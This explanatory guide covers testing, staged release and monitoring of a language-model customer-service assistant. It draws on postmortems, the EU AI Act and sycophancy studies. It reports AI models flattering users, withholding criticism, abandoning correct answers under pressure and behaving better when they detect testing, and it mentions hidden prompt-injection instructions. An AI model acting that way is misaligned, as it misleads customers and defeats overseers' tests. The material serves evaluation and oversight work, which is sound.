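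The deployers in the Singapore pilot had different priorities from OWASP's voters, with inaccuracy well ahead of every other risk and security near the bottom. One reason may be that twelve of the seventeen products served the deployers' own staff, who have less reason to attack them. The refund assistant is open to the public and can pay out money, so the shop can't neglect attackers, though most customers who misstate the returns policy will have made an honest mistake.

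### What deployers leave to the model maker

Model makers release most major models with a *system card*, which describes the model and its safety tests. The tests usually cover harmful requests, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, bias, and help with hacking or weapons. Some cards also report tests for sycophancy and deception.

A business can reasonably leave some safety testing to the model's maker. An online shop cannot judge whether a model could help somebody build a chemical weapon, and a model that refuses such requests elsewhere will probably refuse them in the shop's customer chat. Safety training can also carry over to conditions it did not cover. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, and its red team found that refusals and resistance to attacks transferred surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

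IMDA treats the maker's results as one factor in estimating how likely a risk is, alongside others such as human oversight and the volume of output, which seems about right. Good results on hateful content could justify a shorter test for it at the shop, but they are no evidence about a refund tool the maker has never seen.

Each part the shop adds can change the model's behaviour. A system prompt that tells the assistant to keep customers happy may make it more likely to agree with them. Attackers can hide instructions in documents, and models struggle to tell these from ordinary text. Tools let the model act on its mistakes. Singapore AISI points out that a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund.

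Fine-tuning trains the model further on the business's own examples, which changes the model itself. IMDA warns that this can weaken safeguards, including those against harmful content, so a business that fine-tunes a model has the least reason to rely on its system card.

The maker's test conditions may also differ from the shop's. The card describes a particular version of the model, and the maker's own chat product may have filters that a business using the model directly doesn't get. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than with customers.

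The additions can also make a product safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attack that works on a model alone may fail against the complete product. They also found that applications built on the same model can have very different weaknesses, so the shop would learn little even from another deployer's clean test result.

Commey's experiment with generic prompt rules showed that a small addition to a prompt can greatly change accuracy. Safety behaviour may be more or less stable than accuracy, and its stability probably depends on the model and the addition.

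The shop can measure the change itself by adapting IMDA's suggestion to test a product with and without each component. It could send the same 300 harmful requests to the bare model and to the finished assistant. If 3 succeeded against the model and 15 against the assistant, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the engineers could add the system prompt, documents and tools one at a time to find the cause. The comparison works only for requests that make sense without the shop's software. The bare model has no refund tool, for example, so the shop can only find out what happens when that tool times out by testing the finished assistant.

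## Staged release and monitoring of live use

A deployer can limit the damage from faults its tests missed by releasing a feature to a few users first and checking the results before releasing it to more. If the results are bad, the deployer returns users to the previous version, which is called a *rollback*.

The shop might plan its release like this (the figures are invented). The existing service could be an older assistant or, at the first launch, the shop's own staff.

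| Stage | What the shop compares | How long | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The assistant's suggested replies with those that staff actually send | Two weeks | Any false refund confirmation |
| 5% of customers | Handovers, errors and repeat contacts with those in the existing service | Two weeks | Any false refund confirmation, or a large rise in repeat contacts |
| A/B test on half of customers | The same figures, plus staff grades for a sample from each half | Four weeks | Repeat contacts at least one percentage point higher |
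| All customers | Each week with earlier weeks | As long as the assistant is in use | Any of the above, which triggers a rollback |

### From staff to all customers

Teams told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is available to correct them. For a support assistant, internal use can mean that staff use it to answer real customers. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system introduced in three phases. At first the software only recorded what staff did. Then the model proposed actions, which staff accepted or overrode. Finally it acted alone where it was reliable enough and left uncertain actions to people. Every override gives the team a labelled mistake, but a busy employee may accept a wrong refund without opening the order.

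The next step is to release the feature to a small share of real traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that starts each new version on 1% to 5% of traffic and monitors customer ratings, errors and how often the agent passes a conversation to staff. At 5%, the refund assistant would handle about 1,150 conversations in two weeks. A fault that occurs once in 500 conversations would have a 90% chance of happening at least once in that time, but one that occurs once in 5,000 would have only a 21% chance. The chance of catching either fault would be lower, because someone would also have to notice it.

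An A/B test needs far more traffic because it has to separate a real difference from chance. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers normally contact it again about the same order within a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%, the shop needs about 14,700 conversations with each version. With customers split evenly between the versions, that takes about eighteen days, plus a week for the last repeat contacts to arrive. If the new version had only 5% of the traffic, the same test would take more than three months. A rise from 10% to 15% would show up at the 5% stage in about five days, so the shop can catch large declines there and use the A/B test to look for modest ones.

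The comparison is only as reliable as its measure. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts graded 747 support interactions from a newly trained agent and a control. The share with at least one consultation error, such as an action the customer didn't need, fell from 25.9% to 9.3%. Customer ratings might have missed some of that improvement or favored a worse agent, as happened when OpenAI tested a more flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

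The British government's chatbot went through a long staged release. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a website pilot in which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, followed by a four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app in which 641 people asked 2,670. In the website pilot, the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how people phrased their questions, so the team had it ask clarifying questions. The team also recorded 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the chatbot into inappropriate or harmful replies, all of which failed.

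On 26 March 2026 the service made the chatbot available to all users of the app without announcing it. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions and performance matched the recent pilot. The latest accuracy figure was 90%, so perhaps a thousand answers in those seven weeks fell short of the service's standard, often because they covered only part of the question. Neither account gives the result that would have stopped the launch. A deployer should write down that threshold beforehand, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain away a bad result.

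### Rolling back

To return to an older version, a team that versions its prompts, model and knowledge base separately needs to save working combinations and restore all the parts together, according to a post on tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog. If the shop restores last month's prompt but keeps the new model, customers get a combination that nobody has tested. The policy pages need more care, because restoring an old copy after a real change in policy would bring back the wrong rules.

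At the first launch there is no older assistant to return to, so rolling back means that staff take over the conversations. The shop can do this only if it still has enough staff. A rollback also doesn't undo what the assistant has already told people. If the assistant has falsely confirmed a series of refunds, the shop has to search its records for the affected customers and pay them.

### How long faults have lasted

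Two accounts from Anthropic show how faults can get through every stage. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the systems that served the company's Claude models in 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes in 2026 to the company's tool for programmers.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
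| A bad setting put stray characters in replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| New code sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (first model) | 9 or 10 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| A fault repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

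The server fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. After an unrelated change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, that share rose to 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message affected. Anthropic normally releases changes to small groups first and runs benchmarks, but neither step revealed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

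A business using the affected model would have changed nothing on its own side. If the shop had rerun its 300-case golden set in early August, only two or three requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and those requests might still have been answered correctly. At the fault's peak, about 48 would have gone to the wrong servers. Running the set every day would have been a reasonable way to detect the fault at its worst, but a poor way to detect it in the first three weeks.

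In 2026 the deletion fault appeared only after a user had left a session idle for over an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic deliberately reduced reasoning to increase speed. Its tests had shown that this slightly lowered intelligence, and the company accepted the loss, but users objected.

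In both years, users' reports prompted the investigations, but Anthropic at first found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version the public gets. It has also promised broader tests, gradual releases and *soak periods* (a fixed time at one stage before the next begins) for changes that might reduce quality. The shop could easily repeat the first mistake if its staff use a practice payment tool that never times out. They should also return to some chats the next day, as customers do.

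### What users' behaviour reveals

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, but few people give them. Langfuse, which sells monitoring software, says customers rarely rate a support chat. In the GOV.UK app pilot, the Government Digital Service analysed 45 survey responses from a group of 641 users. If its figure of 73% who found the chatbot useful comes from those 45 people, the true share could be from about 59% to 84%, even if the respondents were typical of the group. Customers may also give a mistake a thumbs up, as with the coat.

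Steady ratings are weak evidence of steady accuracy. The support agent with errors in 9.3% of interactions went into general use, and its average daily satisfaction score stayed between 4.08 and 4.10 over five weeks of monitoring. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* also reports no operational incidents in that time. At the shop, a 9.3% error rate would mean 4,650 conversations with errors a month, and a satisfaction score could stay flat with that many errors or half as many. Expert review continued after the release and could detect changes in accuracy that would not show in the scores.

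Complaints contain more detail than ratings, and they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. But customers complain only about mistakes they notice. A customer whose $60 refund never arrives will probably write in after a week or two, but one who is wrongly told that the thirty-day return period for her mattress has ended may believe the assistant and keep the mattress.

A rise in handovers to staff can show that the assistant is getting questions it can't answer. A fall is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have improved or may have started answering questions it should pass on. To tell which, staff have to read some of the conversations it didn't hand over.

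Repeat contact is probably the best of these signals for false refund confirmations, since the customer has a reason to contact the shop again. But it comes days later, and some customers get back in touch about something else. Langfuse advises comparing each type of enquiry with its own past figures, because normal rates differ. After Christmas, for example, a jump in the shop's overall repeat contacts might only mean that more people were returning presents.

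### Recording what happened and judging whether it was right

A *trace* is a log of the steps a system took, including its searches and tool calls. For the missing $60 refund, it would contain the customer's message, the call to the refund tool, the timeout, and the reply saying the money was on its way. That is enough to find the fault, but nothing in the trace marks the reply as false.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports how often calls to language models fail, which software can count without judging any answers. The company sells monitoring tools, and its figures come from more than a thousand customers. In March 2026, 2% of their calls returned an error, down from 5% in February. Almost a third of the March errors were rate limits, meaning the customer had sent more requests than the model maker would accept. These figures are useful for keeping a service running, but they don't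 measure whether the answers in the other 98% of calls were correct.

Traces can also show that a system has started to behave differently. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 of her session files. She found that Claude had moved from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms matched closely. The shop could similarly track how often its assistant opens the order record before discussing a refund. If the share dropped from 95% to 70% in a week, an engineer should investigate, even if no one had found a wrong answer.

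The shop has to judge answers against a source, such as the payment records for the false confirmation or the policy page for the coat. A program can compare announced refunds with payments in every live conversation, though it may miss an oddly worded announcement. The mattress answer is harder to catch because it agrees with the general returns page that the search fetched. A reviewer will notice the mistake only if she knows about the hundred-night trial.

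*Online evaluation* means grading answers given to real users, and an LLM judge can grade all of them. Elastic (2026), a search software company, grades all of its support assistant's language model traffic for sentiment, answer quality and technical accuracy. Rare faults would still be hard to find if the shop did this with the typical judge from the student-feedback study, which passed 96% of good answers and failed 25% of bad ones. With one bad answer in 5,000 conversations, the judge would flag two or three of the month's ten bad answers, along with about 2,000 good ones. Staff would need about 67 hours to read them all at two minutes each.

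### Reading a sample

Somebody has to read conversations, at least to check whether each automatic signal means anything. Anthropic recommends reading a sample every week. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automatic monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review, and calls reading logs systematically central to finding faults.

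Reading a random sample of conversations is a good way to measure common faults. Suppose the shop's staff read 1% of each month's 50,000 conversations. That is 500 conversations, or about seventeen hours of work. If 25 of them contain a bad answer, the shop can estimate that 5% of all that month's conversations do, give or take two percentage points.

A fault that occurs once in 5,000 conversations happens about ten times a month. The chance that the sample contains at least one case is

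1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If the reviewer catches only a quarter of bad answers, the 1/5,000 becomes 1/20,000 and the chance of noticing the fault falls to about 2.5%. The shop would then take more than three years on average to notice it, and about 400 customers would have run into it by that time. For a 95% chance of noticing the fault within a month, a perfect reviewer would have to read about 15,000 conversations. A reviewer who catches a quarter of bad answers would have to read about 60,000, which is more than the shop has in a month.

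A human reviewer could well catch fewer than a quarter of some kinds of fault. For example, a reviewer who sees only the chat will approve nearly all messages that falsely confirm a refund. Showing the payment record next to each conversation would help more than doubling the sample would.

The shop can also choose which conversations to review based on risk. At the rates assumed earlier for the golden set, the refund tool times out in 500 conversations a month, and the assistant wrongly confirms the refund in 100 of those. A random sample of 250 conversations a month would include one of these errors every other month, on average. If the staff instead read 250 of the conversations with timeouts, their sample would include about 50.

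But a list of risky topics covers only the risks the team knows about. The team wouldn't have listed mattress questions if it hadn't known that mattresses had a different returns period. A random sample gives every conversation the same chance of being read, including those with faults nobody has imagined, so the shop should split its reading between listed topics and a random sample, as it did with its test cases.

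To estimate the overall fault rate, the business then has to weight each conversation staff read by the number it represents. Suppose staff read 250 of the 500 conversations that timed out and find 50 faults, then read 250 of the other 49,500 and find two. Each timeout they read represents two conversations and each of the others represents 198, so the estimate is 100 + 396 faults, or about 1% of the month's conversations. Without the weights, the rate would be 52 faults in 500 conversations, or more than 10%. Most of the weighted estimate depends on the two faults found outside the timeouts, and staff could easily have found none or four by chance.

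### Sending uncertain answers to experts

Several companies use a model's confidence to decide when to involve a person. In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, every team with an LLM judge also used human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and the teams sent low-scoring responses to experts and randomly sampled some high-scoring ones. The agent in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* hands over a conversation if its confidence is low, it can't retrieve the data it needs, or the situation falls outside its defined routines.

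Having experts read the low-scoring answers is an efficient use of their time as long as those answers are in fact worse. Suppose a tenth of the shop's 50,000 conversations get low scores and a fifth of those contain a bad answer, compared with 2% of the rest. Reading the 5,000 low-scoring conversations would be roughly one full-time job, and the experts would find 1,000 bad answers. They would miss another 900 in the 45,000 conversations they didn't read.

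Review misses those 900 bad answers because the confidence score only predicts whether an answer is right, and whatever misleads the assistant can also make the score too high. In the mattress case, the search returns a clear rule and the reply follows it, so nothing looks uncertain. In the coat case, a judge given only the conversation sees a customer and an assistant who agree about sixty days. Sending experts more of the low-scoring answers would not catch a mistake that scores near the top; only the random sample of high-scoring answers can. A 1% sample would be 450 conversations with about nine bad answers among them, enough to show the shop that its scores were missing mistakes.

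*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a support system that passes unresolved conversations to staff, who label the evidence that would have answered the customer. Labelling is part of their normal work, so the company gets good test cases with little extra effort. Records of live conversations also feed review queues and sets of conversations for retesting. They don't change the rules or prompts automatically, so the company can still trace each change and reverse it. However, a customer who accepts a wrong answer has no unresolved question, and her conversation may never reach the staff who do the labelling.

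### The duty to monitor under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make monitoring compulsory for features whose uses it classes as high-risk. *Article 26* of the Act lists what deployers of such systems must do. They must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it according to its instructions for use, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately.

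None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Those rules mainly concern telling people about the use of AI.

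The refund assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses, and explaining a returns policy is none of these. If the shop began offering instalment plans and let the assistant assess whether customers could afford them, the high-risk rules would probably apply.

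The shop might then have heavier duties than those in Article 26. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, while a "provider" develops one, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A business that builds a feature on somebody else's model can be both. Providers of high-risk systems need a plan for *post-market monitoring*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

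Systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin will come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the model underlying a language model feature may bring the feature under these duties, if the replacement counts as a significant change. The European Union has told the Commission to include Article 26 in its guidelines on applying the Act.

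## Why testing misses sycophancy

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it, including most of what a careful deployer does.

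### How the GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account, which the table summarises.

| Review | What it examined | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in use, judged by experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
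| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No release test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not explicitly flag it, because some of them were more worried about changes in the model's tone and style. The company was researching related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet added that work to its release checks. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, so a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a launch.

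A few testers felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good scores. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a review like this produces hundreds of signals, and argues that AI researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. The testers look right in hindsight, but Lambert also says that odd-feeling models are common, and OpenAI didn't report in its account how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If testers object to half of all updates, an objection is weak evidence. A deployer can learn more from an objection by asking the tester which conversations felt wrong and writing twenty similar test cases before deciding.

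OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback showed that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. The refund shop could not count on such a quick warning. If one customer in a hundred misstates the returns policy, the shop has about 33 of these conversations in two days, and the customers who get a wrong promise leave satisfied.

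OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Models can be sycophantic even if they weren't trained on user ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, when a model learns from example answers, each had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The models had between three and eight billion parameters, so larger ones may differ, and the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of one unusual update. But it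 means a deployer should test any model it buys for sycophancy.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems, including deception and personality, block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

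OpenAI has since included a sycophancy evaluation in the system card for GPT-5, a later model. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) followed that October, after an update meant to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, and OpenAI reports that it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. For the same release, OpenAI created a test set for emotional reliance, one of the subjects it had left out of its release checks in April.

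### Questions that contain no opinion

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much sycophancy a neutral question can miss. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and first asked seven models to comment on "the narrator's actions", using five neutral wordings and taking the majority verdict. They then sent each model the same posts as ordinary user messages. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply implied that the person had acted wrongly, and its labels agreed well with those of three human experts on a sample.

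Llama 3.3 70B criticised the narrator in 175 of the 200 posts, but it withheld that criticism in 81 of those 175 (46.3%) when the narrator was the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, withholding 52 of 188 criticisms (27.7%). Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama criticised the user in only one of the 25 posts where it had earlier cleared the narrator.

Some of this gap may not be sycophancy. The first prompt asked for an opinion on the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post. A model might leave out its criticism because nobody had asked for an assessment, and the labelling scheme would count that reply as clearing the user. Whatever the cause, a test that asks for a verdict on a third person will overestimate how often users hear the criticism.

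When the system prompt said that the user had recently been lonely, the share of withheld criticisms rose by a further 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress added 10.3 points and joy 7.8. In a second experiment, on 400 posts stating unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing outright. More often they softened their disagreement or avoided taking a position. GPT-4o became much more evasive when told that the user was angry.

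The shop's grading criteria should therefore cover evasion. Suppose an upset customer insists that she has sixty days, and the assistant replies that it understands her frustration and will gladly help with her return. The reply contains no false statement about the policy, but she will still post the coat because the assistant hasn't told her about the thirty-day limit. This reply would pass a criterion that only forbids false claims, so the test should also require the assistant to state the limit.

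### A paired test for the refund assistant

The shop can measure the effect by running each case twice with the same order, policy page and correct answer, changing only the customer's claim. In the neutral version, she gives the delivery date and asks whether she can return the coat. In the insistent version, she gives the same date, says that the shop allows sixty days, and repeats this if the assistant corrects her.

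Suppose the assistant gets 92 of 100 neutral cases right but only 70 of 100 insistent ones (the figures are invented). Testing on a golden set with only neutral questions would give a score of 92% and miss the 22-point drop.

| | Right when the customer insists | Wrong when the customer insists |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked neutrally | 68 | 24 |
| Wrong when asked neutrally | 2 | 6 |

In the 24 cases at the top right, the assistant gave the correct rule when the customer was neutral but abandoned it when the customer was insistent. These make up 26% of the 92 cases it answered correctly for the neutral customer. The six cases it got wrong both times are ordinary errors. The engineers might fix those by improving the search or rewriting the policy page, but these changes may do little for the other 24.

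Only the 26 pairs whose result changed carry information about the difference. If insistence had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 is about one in 95,000. This calculation is *McNemar's test*, which Li, Menon and colleagues also used. With b pairs that got worse, c that got better and n pairs in all, the approximate 95% margin of error on the fall is

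1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here that comes to nine points, so the true fall is probably between 13 and 31 points. The shop could also run the neutral version a second time. If several answers change between the neutral runs, some of the 26 changes are random variation.

A larger random sample of real conversations would not reveal the problem as clearly. If 1% of customers insist on a wrong reading, and the assistant answers them correctly 70% of the time and everyone else 92% of the time, its overall accuracy is 91.8%. That is only about 0.2 points lower than if insistence made no difference, but it means 150 wrong answers a month instead of 40 in the 500 conversations with insistent customers. The shop needs a separate score for these cases, and 70% would be far below its 98% threshold.

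### What approval measures

An A/B test that compares user ratings can favour the more sycophantic version. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people on a forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

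Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of using the system again 13% higher. They also trusted it more and often called it "objective" or "fair". In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. So users in an A/B test would have chosen the version that gave them worse advice, at least if repairing the relationship was the right thing to do.

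The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. They don't show how people would rate a polite correction about a returns policy. A customer might prefer agreement even more strongly there, since the wrong answer is that she can have a refund. That preference might reverse once the shop refuses the return. A rating collected after the shop has processed the return would be a better guide than one collected at the end of the chat, although it would arrive too late for a short A/B test.

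People don't like every kind of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else, and separated three aspects of sycophancy. Readers tended to think well of a chatbot that seemed excited and badly of one that grovelled, and their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. These results don't conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, because being flattered may feel different from watching a stranger be flattered. But they suggest that customers might complain about an assistant that grovels and not about one that cheerfully agrees to sixty days.

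The effect on the shop's average rating would depend on how many conversations changed. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken customer raises her rating from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. If this happens in 1% of conversations, the average rises by 0.005, which nobody would notice. If a new system prompt makes the assistant flatter everyone, and all the ratings rise by half a point, the A/B test will show a clear improvement. The shop would release the worse assistant in both cases, because its ratings didn't fall.

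### Friendlier models with the same benchmark scores

Businesses often want an assistant to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for warmth affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then compared each warm model with the original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

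The warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. When the user also expressed emotion, it was 12.1 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold and direct, and their accuracy stayed roughly the same or improved. Retraining in itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the increase in errors.

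The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A business that checked only these results would have concluded that the warm model was just as good.

Standard tests can detect part of the problem, though according to the paper's abstract they may fail to. The question sets on which the warm models did worse are also widely used, and errors rose by 4.9 to 8.6 points on each set even when the question didn't include a user's opinion. A shop with a large enough neutral golden set might therefore notice that a warmer assistant had become less accurate, but it would underestimate the drop in accuracy with customers who had the policy wrong.

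Most deployers don't retrain models, but they do write system prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, but it still fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another when the question included a wrong belief. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy. The shop can check by rerunning its 100 pairs whenever someone edits the assistant's tone instructions, even if the edit doesn't mention the returns policy.

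### Failures after the first reply

Many test cases end after one answer, so they miss what happens when a customer disputes it. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built 500 scenarios in which a language model plays a user who repeats a request, cites personal experience or pushes back. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies. The simulated user follows a plan but reacts to what the tested model writes, so it doesn't send scripted messages that no longer fit the conversation.

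Eight models from 2026 were tested on the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. With an ordinary system prompt, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra had a rate of 27.4%. The most common failure, which occurred in a third of the conversations on average, was abandoning a well-supported position when the user applied pressure but offered no new evidence.

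The researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and, where they could, kept one that had already made a particular model fail. That is a sensible way to build a difficult test, like the forced timeouts in the shop's golden set, but it raises the failure rate. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often the models are sycophantic in normal use.

Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. Each conversation has five replies, so 80% would be expected to come after the first if failures were spread evenly. The pressure seems to have an effect, but a smaller one than the 94% suggests. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of these failures. For the shop, this means letting the insistent customer object at least twice before anyone grades the conversation.

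Some assistants also remember earlier conversations. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. Lambert points out that such features are very hard to test because the tester has to invent many users with different histories.

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested four small open models with stored memories. When a memory contradicted the evidence the model was given, three of the models followed the memory in at least 96% of cases. Deleting all memories prevented many of these errors but made the models far less useful, partly because some questions could be answered only from memory. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 13.5% without memories and 44.0% with a filter that kept, reworded or dropped each memory. Rewording presented a memory as the user's belief rather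 than an established fact.

Larger current models may resist false memories much better. The shop can check by running its neutral cases first with an empty history, then with a saved note that the customer believes she has sixty days. It could also stop the assistant from storing customers' claims about the policy, since the policy page is always available.

### Two judges, two rates

A measured sycophancy rate depends heavily on which model grades the answers. Sharma and colleagues had three language models grade the same answers. For Phi-3.5 Mini with no memories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 6.67% of the answers sycophantic and GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.30%. If the shop had those two models grade 100 replies to insistent customers, one might label 7 sycophantic and the other 35.

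The researchers treat this as a low-confidence result, and some of the disagreement came from faulty labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o-mini marked 11.6% of answers as both correct and endorsing the user's misconception, a contradiction the other two judges almost never produced. One answer it marked this way said that camels' humps store fat and called the idea that they store water a common misconception. The judges also seemed to disagree about hedged answers, which neither endorse a false belief nor refute it.

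FIGS has better evidence for its judge. Pulipaka and colleagues compared the judge's 1-to-4 scores with human labels, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For sycophancy, agreement was 0.75 on the validation examples and 0.63 on a separate test set. The test figure is fairer, and it is close to the 0.60 agreement between the human labellers. So the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but people often disagree about how sycophantic a reply is.

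Comparisons are usually more reliable than absolute rates. Sharma and colleagues found that the judges mostly agreed on how sycophancy changed when the researchers pushed a model towards or away from it. But the judges often disagreed about which of two memory filters worked better, so small differences remain doubtful.

A lenient judge would also make the fall in the shop's paired test look smaller. With the typical judge from the student-feedback study, the scores of 92% and 70% would appear as about 94% and 90%, so a 22-point fall would look like less than five points. The shop can avoid much of this error by asking the judge whether the reply states the thirty-day limit and whether it accepts the coat, instead of whether it is "sycophantic".

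### When agreement is good service

A shopkeeper might object that this kind of testing penalizes assistants for being polite. Customers expect sympathy, and many businesses bend their rules to keep a regular customer. An assistant that argues over every point could cost the shop more than accepting a few late returns would.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines a reply as sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the reply moves towards it, and that movement makes the reply less accurate, less independent or less complete. This definition has been tried on only 48 examples, but it works well for the shop.

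An assistant that tells the customer it is disappointing to miss the deadline is being sympathetic, because it has not changed its answer, but one that tells her the limit is sixty days is being sycophantic. If the shop allows exceptions for regular customers, the assistant can say that the limit is thirty days and that the shop will accept the coat this time. The shop takes the coat back in both cases, so a test that checked only for that could not distinguish this reply from the sycophantic one. With the exception, however, the shop has chosen to be generous, and the customer knows the real limit next time.

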